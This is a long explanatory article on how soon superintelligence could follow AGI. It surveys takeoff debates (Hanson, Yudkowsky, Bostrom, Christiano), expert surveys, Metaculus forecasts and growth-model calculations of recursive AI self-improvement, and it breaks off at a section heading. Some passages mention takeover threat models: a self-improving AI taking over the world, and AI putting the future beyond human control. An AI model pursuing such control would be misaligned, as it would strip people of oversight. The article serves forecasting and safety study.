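In 2008 Hanson debated the speed of takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected one AI system to improve itself so fast that it would leave everything else behind within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. His endpoint was a system that could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop. In *When Is “Soon”?*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson summed up the scenario as a harmless-looking machine in a basement that grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

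Yudkowsky's main reason was that human researchers can improve their tools but can't redesign their own brains. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thought would get better at making further improvements. He also thought a few deep insights could matter enormously, since a fairly small difference in brain design separates humans from chimpanzees.

Hanson thought of intelligence as a large collection of skills and knowledge, most of it built up through small innovations by many people. Firms buy, copy and share those innovations, so he saw no reason for one small project to outgrow the rest of the world. Growth could still be fast, but he expected the gains to be spread over a great many contributors. He had studied how farming and then industry each made the economy grow far faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, using the same kind of comparison, notes that another change of similar size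 would have the world economy doubling about every two weeks.

Yudkowsky restated his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its new abilities to improve itself. If the first round adds 10 units of ability and each later round adds 20% more than the last, the gains run 10, 12, 14.4 and keep growing. If each later round adds 20% less, they run 10, 8, 6.4 and never total more than 50. Yudkowsky thought human evolution was evidence for the first pattern, since larger and better brains kept producing large gains in ability. He admitted that this evidence was indirect and called for more formal work.

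They also disagreed about which evidence counts. Yudkowsky argued that economic history can't settle the matter, because human brains stayed much the same throughout it. Hanson replied that people should test their concepts on familiar cases before trusting them on an unfamiliar one. More recent scenarios combine their views. Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers resemble Hanson's many contributors, but a few companies would own them, so one company could still pull far ahead, as Yudkowsky feared.

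### Chalmers's steps and Bostrom's classes

*The Singularity*, a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, divides the path to superintelligence into three stages: AI, which has human-level intelligence; AI+, which is more intelligent than humans; and AI++, or superintelligence, which is far more intelligent than humans. Chalmers argues that AI+ will come soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. By "soon after" he means within years or decades, so the two steps together could take from a few years to several decades. He expects this progress because people will probably build AI by a method that they, and later the AI itself, can improve.

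The paper also includes a much shorter figure, four years, but only as an illustration. Chalmers imagines that each machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. He adds that physics would stop the series long before it became infinite.

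The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained in a piece for IEET that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper ranks the three but gives no test for when each has been reached. Hanson objected that ordinary historical trends already point to vastly greater mental capacity within centuries, so a prediction on that scale doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

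Years before his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might be quick. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, a transcript of a talk, quotes his view that reaching human level looks much harder than that step. The book divides takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). It measures them from roughly human-level general intelligence to a system far beyond the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* set a much lower threshold, requiring only that a superintelligence be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

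Bostrom expresses the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose, with invented units, that engineers supply 10 units of effort a month and each point of intelligence takes 5 units. The system gains 2 points a month and needs 30 months to gain 60. If it then contributes 40 units a month of its own, it gains 10 points a month and the same gain takes 6 months. But if each point also comes to need five times as much effort, or 25 units, the system again gains 2 points a month and its help saves no time.

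Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was improbable and expected any takeoff to be explosive. He expected the effort put into improving the system to surge as investors took notice and the system began to do most of that work itself. Improvement might also stay easy around human level, because the system could read the world's books and run on far more of the existing computers. These arguments give clearer reasons to doubt a takeoff lasting decades than to choose between years and days.

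Hanson answered in a 2014 blog post, "I Still Don't Get Foom". He accepted that machines would eventually outdo people at nearly every mental task, but still found it implausible that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go from weaker than a single human to stronger than everyone else within weeks. Bostrom's ratio doesn't resolve the disagreement, because nobody knows how to measure recalcitrance before the takeoff begins.

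### Why "slow" can still mean years

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed a test that economists could apply. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling. The four-year period must come first because any four years that include a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever sustained.

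Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy in a year, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful, and companies will use it. People who expect a sudden jump often cite the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for being good at technology, whereas AI developers try to make every generation of systems useful.

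A takeoff that passes his test can still be over within a decade. If world output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, the whole sequence would take seven years. AISafety.info likewise notes that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion last years and not centuries. The same word therefore covers very different lengths of time:

| Author | Slower kind of takeoff | Faster kind of takeoff |
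|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Soft: years | Hard: perhaps under 100 hours |
| Bostrom | Slow: decades or centuries; moderate: months or years | Fast: minutes to days |
| Christiano | Slow: a four-year doubling of output comes first | Fast: no four-year doubling comes first |

Christiano's slow takeoff would usually be a moderate one for Bostrom. Two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may disagree by decades.

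Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, objected to measuring takeoff by economic output in *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020). He argued that AI could put the future beyond human control before output accelerates. A laboratory might go from AGI to superintelligence in six months while regulation and slow adoption spread the economic effects over a decade. World output would then double over four years before it first doubled within a single year, so the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test.

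## What do surveys, forecasting platforms and laboratory leaders estimate?

The older estimates mostly came from individual writers. Since 2012, several groups have asked larger numbers of AI researchers and forecasters how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. The researchers' answers imply that it would probably take more than a decade, while forecasters on the platform Metaculus estimate a little over two years. Heads of AI companies more often predict when very capable AI will arrive than how long this step would last.

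### The poll of 2012–13

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013. They used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is close to the DeepMind report's definition of AGI. They avoided the term AGI because they thought it would link the questionnaire to one camp.

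Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that within two years and within thirty years afterwards there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
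|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The 75% depends heavily on who replied. People at the AGI conferences, who had already chosen to work on general intelligence, supplied 72 of the 170 responses and were by far the most confident. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises the sample for the same reason, and counts only the 29 most-cited authors as leading experts. Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that respondents expect superintelligence to follow in less than thirty years, but the median answer among the most-cited authors gave that a 50% chance.

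Individual answers also varied widely. The mean probability for two years was 19%, almost double the median, because a minority thought a fast takeoff quite likely. The standard deviation for thirty years was 35 percentage points.

People who think the whole subject is confused may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't answered and got three more replies. They compared only the dates those three gave for HLMI, so we can't tell whether sceptics would have expected a longer gap between HLMI and superintelligence. They describe their aim as gauging perceptions, not producing well-founded predictions.

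Together, the two percentages limit what the typical duration could be. If the chance rises in a straight line from 10% at two years to 75% at thirty, it passes 50% after about 19 years. If it follows a log-normal curve, which climbs faster at first and has a long tail, it passes 50% after about 12 years. Both calculations assume that the two medians represent one person's view, which they may not.

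### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It also uses the term HLMI but defines it much more strictly, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that did most jobs as well as a typical person would count as HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's poll but not in these surveys, so they measure the time to superintelligence from different starting points.

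AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) invited researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 people (15%) responded. Each participant got one of three questions about what would follow HLMI, and each question has only about 300 answers.

In one question, participants estimated the chance that AI would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. In another, they estimated the chance that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, over the same periods. For the last question, they read the argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They then chose one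 of five bands for the likelihood that this argument was broadly correct.

The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* sets the median answers from three rounds side by side, with the number of responses in brackets:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
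| Dramatic technological speed-up within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

In 2023, the median respondent gave the explosion argument about an even chance of being right, but opinions varied widely: 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be right, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, calls explosive progress after HLMI possible but improbable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the later results, concludes that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave the possibility substantial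 credence.

If the chance of superintelligence is 10% after two years and 60% after thirty, it passes 50% after about 19 years on a log-normal curve and 24 on a straight line. Both figures are longer than the earlier poll's, even though this survey counts from a more capable system. But it also defines superintelligence more strictly, as AI that is vastly better than humans at *all* professions instead of greatly better at most.

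The answers hardly changed between rounds, although the researchers' expected date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. They may think the time from HLMI to superintelligence doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. But people also choose round numbers like 10% and 20% when they have little evidence, and a few hundred quick answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

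Over both periods, researchers thought a tenfold speed-up in technological progress was more likely than vastly better AI, which is more puzzling. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the difference. The views are also compatible if a huge number of machines, none of them vastly better than a person, could together speed up research.

AI Impacts explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a large enough fall in price would count. If computing costs fell fourfold a year, the minimum that Genewein and colleagues estimate, HLMI would cost less than a thousandth as much after five years. Someone who expected this and read the question literally would put the probability of vastly better machines within thirty years near 100%. The median answer was 60%, which suggests that many respondents considered only ability.

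AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, puts the new median date for HLMI at 2042 but gives no figure for what would follow. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey recruits from. Those researchers know the most about how much AI already speeds up AI research, though they also have a financial stake in AI's success.

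In 2023, senior researchers (those with more than 1,000 citations) were also only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to opinions about whether HLMI would have extremely bad effects, but it doesn't report whether seniority affected estimates of the time to superintelligence.

### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. These are nearly the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks. The 2023 forecasts gave an even chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they note that those asked about occupations had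 to think about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

A change of wording that moves a date by 69 years could easily change an estimated duration of ten or twenty years. The form of the question also matters. Grace and colleagues got a date 17 years away when they asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, but 34 years away when they specified the years and asked for the probabilities.

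Müller and Bostrom, like AI Impacts, asked respondents how likely superintelligence was within a fixed number of years, a format that tends to produce later dates. If it also lengthens estimates of an interval, the researchers expect a shorter gap than their answers suggest. Even half of AI Impacts' 19 to 24 years would be about a decade.

Asking only about two and thirty years also leaves out the period between them, which matters most here. A researcher who expects the step to take four years and one who expects it to take twenty-five could both answer 10% for two years and 90% for thirty. Asking about five and ten years as well would have separated their answers.

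*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing and selection effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. The selection effects may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. In surveys about superintelligence, that optimism would probably shorten the estimates, whereas the fixed-years effect lengthens them, and nobody knows how far the two cancel out.

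### Metaculus: a little over two years

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who signs up into a community prediction. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked users how many months would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI.

Weak AGI means a single system that can do well in a text-only Turing test, interpret ambiguous sentences, get a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US university entrance exam) and learn to play an old Atari game. The superintelligent AI must match or beat the best people in each field at any task that people could do in 2021, including physical work.

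In October 2026 the median on Metaculus was 28.1 months, from 357 forecasters:

| Date | Median, months | Middle half of the probability, months |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 48 | – |
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12 to 142 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8 to 120 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 | 9 to 135 |
| Earlier in 2026 | 34.5 | 9 to 124 |
| October 2026 | 28.1 | 8 to 117 |

Most of the fall in the median came before mid-2025. Since then it has moved between about 28 and 35 months without a clear trend, despite rapid progress in AI.

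The median of about two years is a poor summary of the forecast because the range is so wide, from a sudden jump to a delay of decades. The forecasters give a 25% chance that the gap will be less than eight and a half months and a 25% chance that it will be nearly ten years or more. In the July 2025 forecast on Metaculus, the chance was 12.1% for a gap of more than 50 years and 1.2% for less than one day.

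Even so, these forecasters expect a much faster transition than the surveyed researchers do. They put the chance of superintelligence within two years at a little under 50%, compared with a median of 10% in the surveys. They also start counting from a far weaker system than AI Impacts' HLMI, which ought to make their interval *longer*.

Part of the explanation may be that one awkward test can delay the start of the interval. AI systems had produced research-level mathematics by October 2026, yet the question about weak AGI was still open, with a median date of September 2027. If AI passes the last of the four tests only after becoming superhuman at most other things, superintelligence could follow soon afterwards. The forecast would then reflect a quirk of the tests as much as the speed of progress.

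Metaculus forecasters also differ from the survey respondents. They choose their own questions, and those who choose one about superintelligence probably take the idea more seriously than the average author at an AI conference. They can also revise their forecasts as news arrives, whereas the survey respondents answered once, in 2023 or earlier. But newer information can't account for all of the disagreement, because casens's question already had a median of three and a half years in November 2024, a year after the survey.

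An older question on the site asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent *oracle* will arrive. An oracle answers questions and doesn't need to act in the world, so it should come no later than an AI that can do everything. The October 2025 medians fit this, at 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.8 months for the superintelligent AI.

The two forecasts are less consistent in other respects. The upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle, against 135 for the more demanding superintelligent AI. Between autumn 2024 and October 2025, the median for the superintelligent AI fell from 48 months on Metaculus to about 33, while the median for the oracle rose slightly from 20.8. If forecasters had come to expect faster AI research, both should have fallen. Only 240 people forecast on one question and 332 on the other, so changes in who was forecasting may have mattered as much as changes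 of mind. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus also gave an almost 15% chance that the oracle would take more than thirty years.

Metaculus can usually show how reliable its forecasters are by scoring them once a question resolves, but its question on the time from AGI to superintelligence is scheduled to resolve in 2200. Neither its forecasters nor the survey respondents can be tested on earlier cases, because there are none. A good record on elections or AI benchmarks is some evidence that a person is careful with probabilities, but it doesn't show that they can judge this interval.

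### Predictions that give only a date

Several other polls cover when superintelligence might arrive, but not how long after AGI. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 senior researchers, all Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reports that, of those who replied, none expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. A Fellow who chose "more than 25 years" might have expected AGI in 2045 and superintelligence a month later, or AGI in 2020 and superintelligence only after a very long wait.

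The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as AI that matches a well-educated person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, and ASI as AI that is considerably better than the best human experts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Only 5.9% thought ASI already existed, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% in more than 25.

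Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 52.4% of the same researchers thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought reaching ASI would. At least one respondent in six therefore thought that ASI needs a breakthrough without saying the same of AGI. People with that view can't easily estimate the interval between the two, because it depends on a discovery nobody has made. The sample is small, though, and Cybernews is a news site with an interest in striking results.

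The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts for one ability that METR measures. The median expert gives an even chance that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, said 2028, and the public said 2037. These forecasts date a single milestone, so they aren't direct estimates of how long the step to ASI will take. But they can be checked within a few years, which makes them a better test of the forecasters.

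An earlier answer from the panel gives some idea of how well experts forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 the members estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave about 81% and another quarter only about 30%. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven, that Mowshowitz credits to Claude and Levent Alpoge stands, AI has helped to solve one fourteen years before the deadline, and the doubtful quarter were much too cautious. They could still be right that superintelligence will take a long time after AGI, since proving theorems is one of the things AI does best.

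Company leaders are more confident. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That is well above the DeepMind report's AGI and well below its ASI, so Amodei's date doesn't measure the time between the two. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, but he was counting from the day he wrote, not from AGI.

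Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, comes closer to giving an interval. In late 2024 he predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo, and was "100%" sure that it would later exceed all humans together. 2025 ended without general agreement that such a system existed, which is a reason to discount any interval inferred from the two predictions.

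Laboratory leaders have seen unreleased models and know their companies' plans, so their opinions deserve some weight. They also need investors to commit enormous sums based on what AI will soon do. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories. Both groups have the same evidence about the step after AGI, except for what the companies have learned about automating their own research.

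### Why the medians can't be subtracted

With so many dates available, it is tempting to subtract the median date for AGI from the median date for ASI. For one person who gives two single dates, such as Kurzweil with 2029 and 2045, that does give the interval, provided the milestones are the right ones. With the medians of a group it can go badly wrong. Suppose three forecasters make these predictions:

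| Forecaster | AGI | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| Ben | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Cleo | 2040 | 2042 | 2 years |
| Median | 2030 | 2040 | 2 years |

The median dates for AGI and ASI are ten years apart, but the median gap between them is two years. The ten-year difference comes from combining Ben's date for AGI with Ana's date for ASI, so it isn't any one person's forecast.

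The difference between the median dates can also understate the median gap. If the three had predicted 2027 and 2035; 2033 and 2034; and 2034 and 2043, the median dates would be two years apart, but the median gap would be eight years.

Means don't have this problem. In the table, the mean dates are five years apart and the mean gap is also five years. But a few extreme answers can change a mean greatly. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The mean excluded people who answered "never", since they gave no year to average.

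The same problem arises within a single person's forecast if it gives probabilities instead of fixed dates. Someone may think that an early AGI would come from a sudden discovery and lead to ASI at once, and that a late one would mean slow progress all the way. The median gap in that person's forecast depends on how the ASI date varies with the AGI date, which can't be worked out from the two medians alone.

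Müller and Bostrom describe an earlier poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. The participants gave an even chance of AI passing the Turing test by 2040 and of it doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. It may be that none of them expected AI to take five years to get from the first to the second, though the gap between the dates is easy to misread that way.

Adding a median gap to a median date is also unreliable. In October 2026, the median date for weak AGI on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. Adding the median gap of 28.1 months puts superintelligence in early January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for the first "general AI system", November 2030. Yet general AI has to pass far easier tests than a superintelligence, though harder ones than weak AGI. About 1,800 people had forecast weak AGI, 1,900 general AI and only 357 the interval, so the three medians come from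 different groups of forecasters as well as different distributions. Learning how long a group expects the interval to be requires asking each member about it directly.

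## How does a feedback loop in AI research become a number of months or years?

Researchers can also calculate the time from AGI to superintelligence instead of polling people. They write an equation for how fast AI research improves AI, choose values for its terms and solve for the time. Most recent calculations adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the chosen values are uncertain, and modest changes in them turn months into decades.

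### The growth equation

The model follows one quantity, *A*, the efficiency of AI software, which multiplied by computing power gives effective compute. Ord gives Jones's equation for its growth as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

The left side is the improvement in efficiency per unit of time. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ measures how much progress increases with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

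The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, any positive β makes the growth rate of efficiency fall as efficiency rises. Each doubling of efficiency cuts that growth rate by about 30% when β is 0.5 and by half when β is 1.

Automation changes this because the researchers are then copies of the software they are improving. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing power, *C*, for running them. A new method that halves the computing power each copy needs lets the company run twice as many copies, so *L* = *C* · *A*. Solomonoff took the same step for hardware prices in 1985. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

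dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Now divide both sides by *A* to get the proportional growth rate, and measure *A* from 1 at the moment of full automation:

growth rate = g · A^s, where s = λ − β

Here *g* is the growth rate at the start. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^*s*. If *s* is 0.5, progress becomes 41% faster with every doubling. If *s* is 0, the pace stays constant, and if *s* is −0.1, it drops by 7% each time. *s* is the speedup from a larger workforce minus the slowdown from harder problems.

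### A worked example

To get a duration, divide each small gain in efficiency by the speed of progress at that point, then add up the results. For a total gain of *M*, the sum is

time = (1 − M^(−s)) / (s · g)

When *s* is exactly 0, the formula becomes ln *M* / *g*.

Aschenbrenner assumes that five orders of magnitude separate an automated researcher from superintelligence, which makes *M* 100,000. This distance is a guess. If efficiency is initially tripling every year, *g* is ln 3, or about 1.1. With *s* at 0.5, *M*^(−*s*) is about 0.003, and the time is 0.997 divided by 0.55, or 1.8 years. The table also gives the time for other distances, and for a case in which full automation immediately makes progress ten times faster.

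| *s* | 1,000-fold gain | 100,000-fold gain | 10-billion-fold gain | 100,000-fold gain after a tenfold jump in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 2 months |
| 0 | 6.3 years | 10.5 years | 21 years | 1 year |
| −0.1 | 9 years | 20 years | 82 years | 2 years |

When *s* is 0.5, the distance to ASI hardly affects how long it takes to get there, because the early gains take up almost all the time. The first tenfold gain takes 15 months and the fifth takes four and a half days. The distance matters a great deal when progress is steady or fading.

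If the pace of progress jumps at the start, every duration is divided by the size of the jump. With a tenfold jump, progress covers the assumed distance in two years even if it is slowing. A negative *s* therefore rules out a self-sustaining explosion, but it does not imply that superintelligence is decades away.

The equation does little to narrow down the size of the jump, because the result depends heavily on λ. If a laboratory went from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones, its workforce would grow about a thousandfold, and the pace of progress would rise by a factor of 1,000^λ, which is ten if λ is one-third and a thousand if λ is 1. A modeller who wants a tenfold jump has to choose a low λ or add the jump as a separate assumption.

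The starting pace is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2 on one standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Chan and colleagues use a rate of about sixfold a year. With *s* at 0.5 and no jump, the step takes 2.1 years at the slower pace and 1.1 years at the faster one.

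The last few days of the accelerating case can't be realistic, because efficiency would be doubling about every 17 hours while a large training run can take three months or more. The equation treats improvement as continuous and leaves out what Ord calls the generation time.

The formula also assumes that the feedback follows a power of *A*. Ord considers a different form, in which each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Growth is then faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If research starts with 20 million automated researchers and a threefold yearly pace, a 100,000-fold gain would take about eight years, compared with 10.5 years under steady growth and 1.8 years in the first row. Nobody has evidence that would settle which form is right for automated research.

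### Returns to research effort

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort and write as *r*. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of new ideas, so *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency triples in a year while effort doubles, *r* is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. When *r* is above 1, λ is larger than β, so *s* is positive and automated research accelerates.

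Authors use the letter *r* for different quantities, so values from different papers may not be comparable. Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β, the exponent of *A* in the automated equation. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, *r* is 2 by the first definition and 1.25 by Ord's. The two definitions are easy to confuse because both put the threshold at 1. Estimates also differ in which research inputs they count. Chan and colleagues point out that they count only labour, which gives a lower *r* than counting all research spending, including equipment, as well-known estimates for other industries do.

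The main estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They took the growth of efficiency from earlier estimates of how quickly software had improved in each field, and measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

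The central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, where the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21. The 90% intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Both include values below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with progress that fades.

Even these wide intervals depend on rough data. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not a yearly series, so they had to assume that progress was constant. They also had to decide which papers to count. Language models use residual connections, a way of passing information between the layers of a network that came largely from computer vision. Counting only language papers would leave out that work, but counting all AI papers would include many that never helped language models.

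Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Each year, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold, staff grew about 2.3-fold, and efficiency roughly tripled. From the company's research budget, they estimated that computing power should have about two-thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one-third. With those weights, research effort grew 3.2-fold a year and *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold. But OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where effort probably grows more slowly, and including it would raise *r* again.

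Under the second measure, if labour accounts for a third of research effort and the supply of chips is fixed, only that third can grow and feed the loop. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would divide every estimate of *r* by three and put them all below 1. Whether automated researchers could make up for scarce chips is unclear, since Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

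### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. They averaged the estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *s* is 0.39. They ignored bottlenecks from computing power and data.

With *s* at 0.39, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace reaches ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings, when efficiency has risen roughly 370-fold. Chan and colleagues took four and a half months for the first doubling and rounded up to nine doublings:

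4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The continuous formula gives a slightly shorter time, 15 months, because in it the pace rises during each doubling as well as between doublings. With the same values, a 100,000-fold gain would take between 16 and 17 months.

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace of progress and leaves out any jump in speed when a company replaces thousands of human researchers with millions of automated ones.

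The value of λ is a more serious problem. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, but Jones's model assumes that λ is at most 1. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio is still reasonably accurate.

An accurate ratio would be enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Since *s* equals λ · (1 − 1/*r*), the speed of the acceleration also depends on λ. Keeping Chan and colleagues' ratio of about 1.39 and their starting pace, but changing λ, gives these results from the continuous formula:

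| λ | *s* | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.39 | 15 months |
| 1.00 | 0.28 | 21 months |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 42 months |

The same evidence about *r* therefore fits anything from 15 months to three and a half years, even before allowing for the uncertainty in *r* itself. If λ is at most 1, *s* can't exceed 1 − 1/*r*, so the worked example's *s* of 0.5 would require an *r* of at least 2, higher than any of the three central estimates.

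Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true *r* might differ from these estimates. One is the growing supply of chips, which also affects Aschenbrenner's figures. The Transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so counting it as pure software progress makes *r* too high for a period when computing power stays fixed. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run or in the tools around a model, and including those could raise *r*.

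The model may also not apply at all. Economists built it for research workforces and productivity that grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that it sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so in the model a sudden, enormous increase in their number produces almost instant progress. In reality, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. This objection is strongest for the initial jump, because the workforce would grow fastest then.

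### Why efficiency is not intelligence

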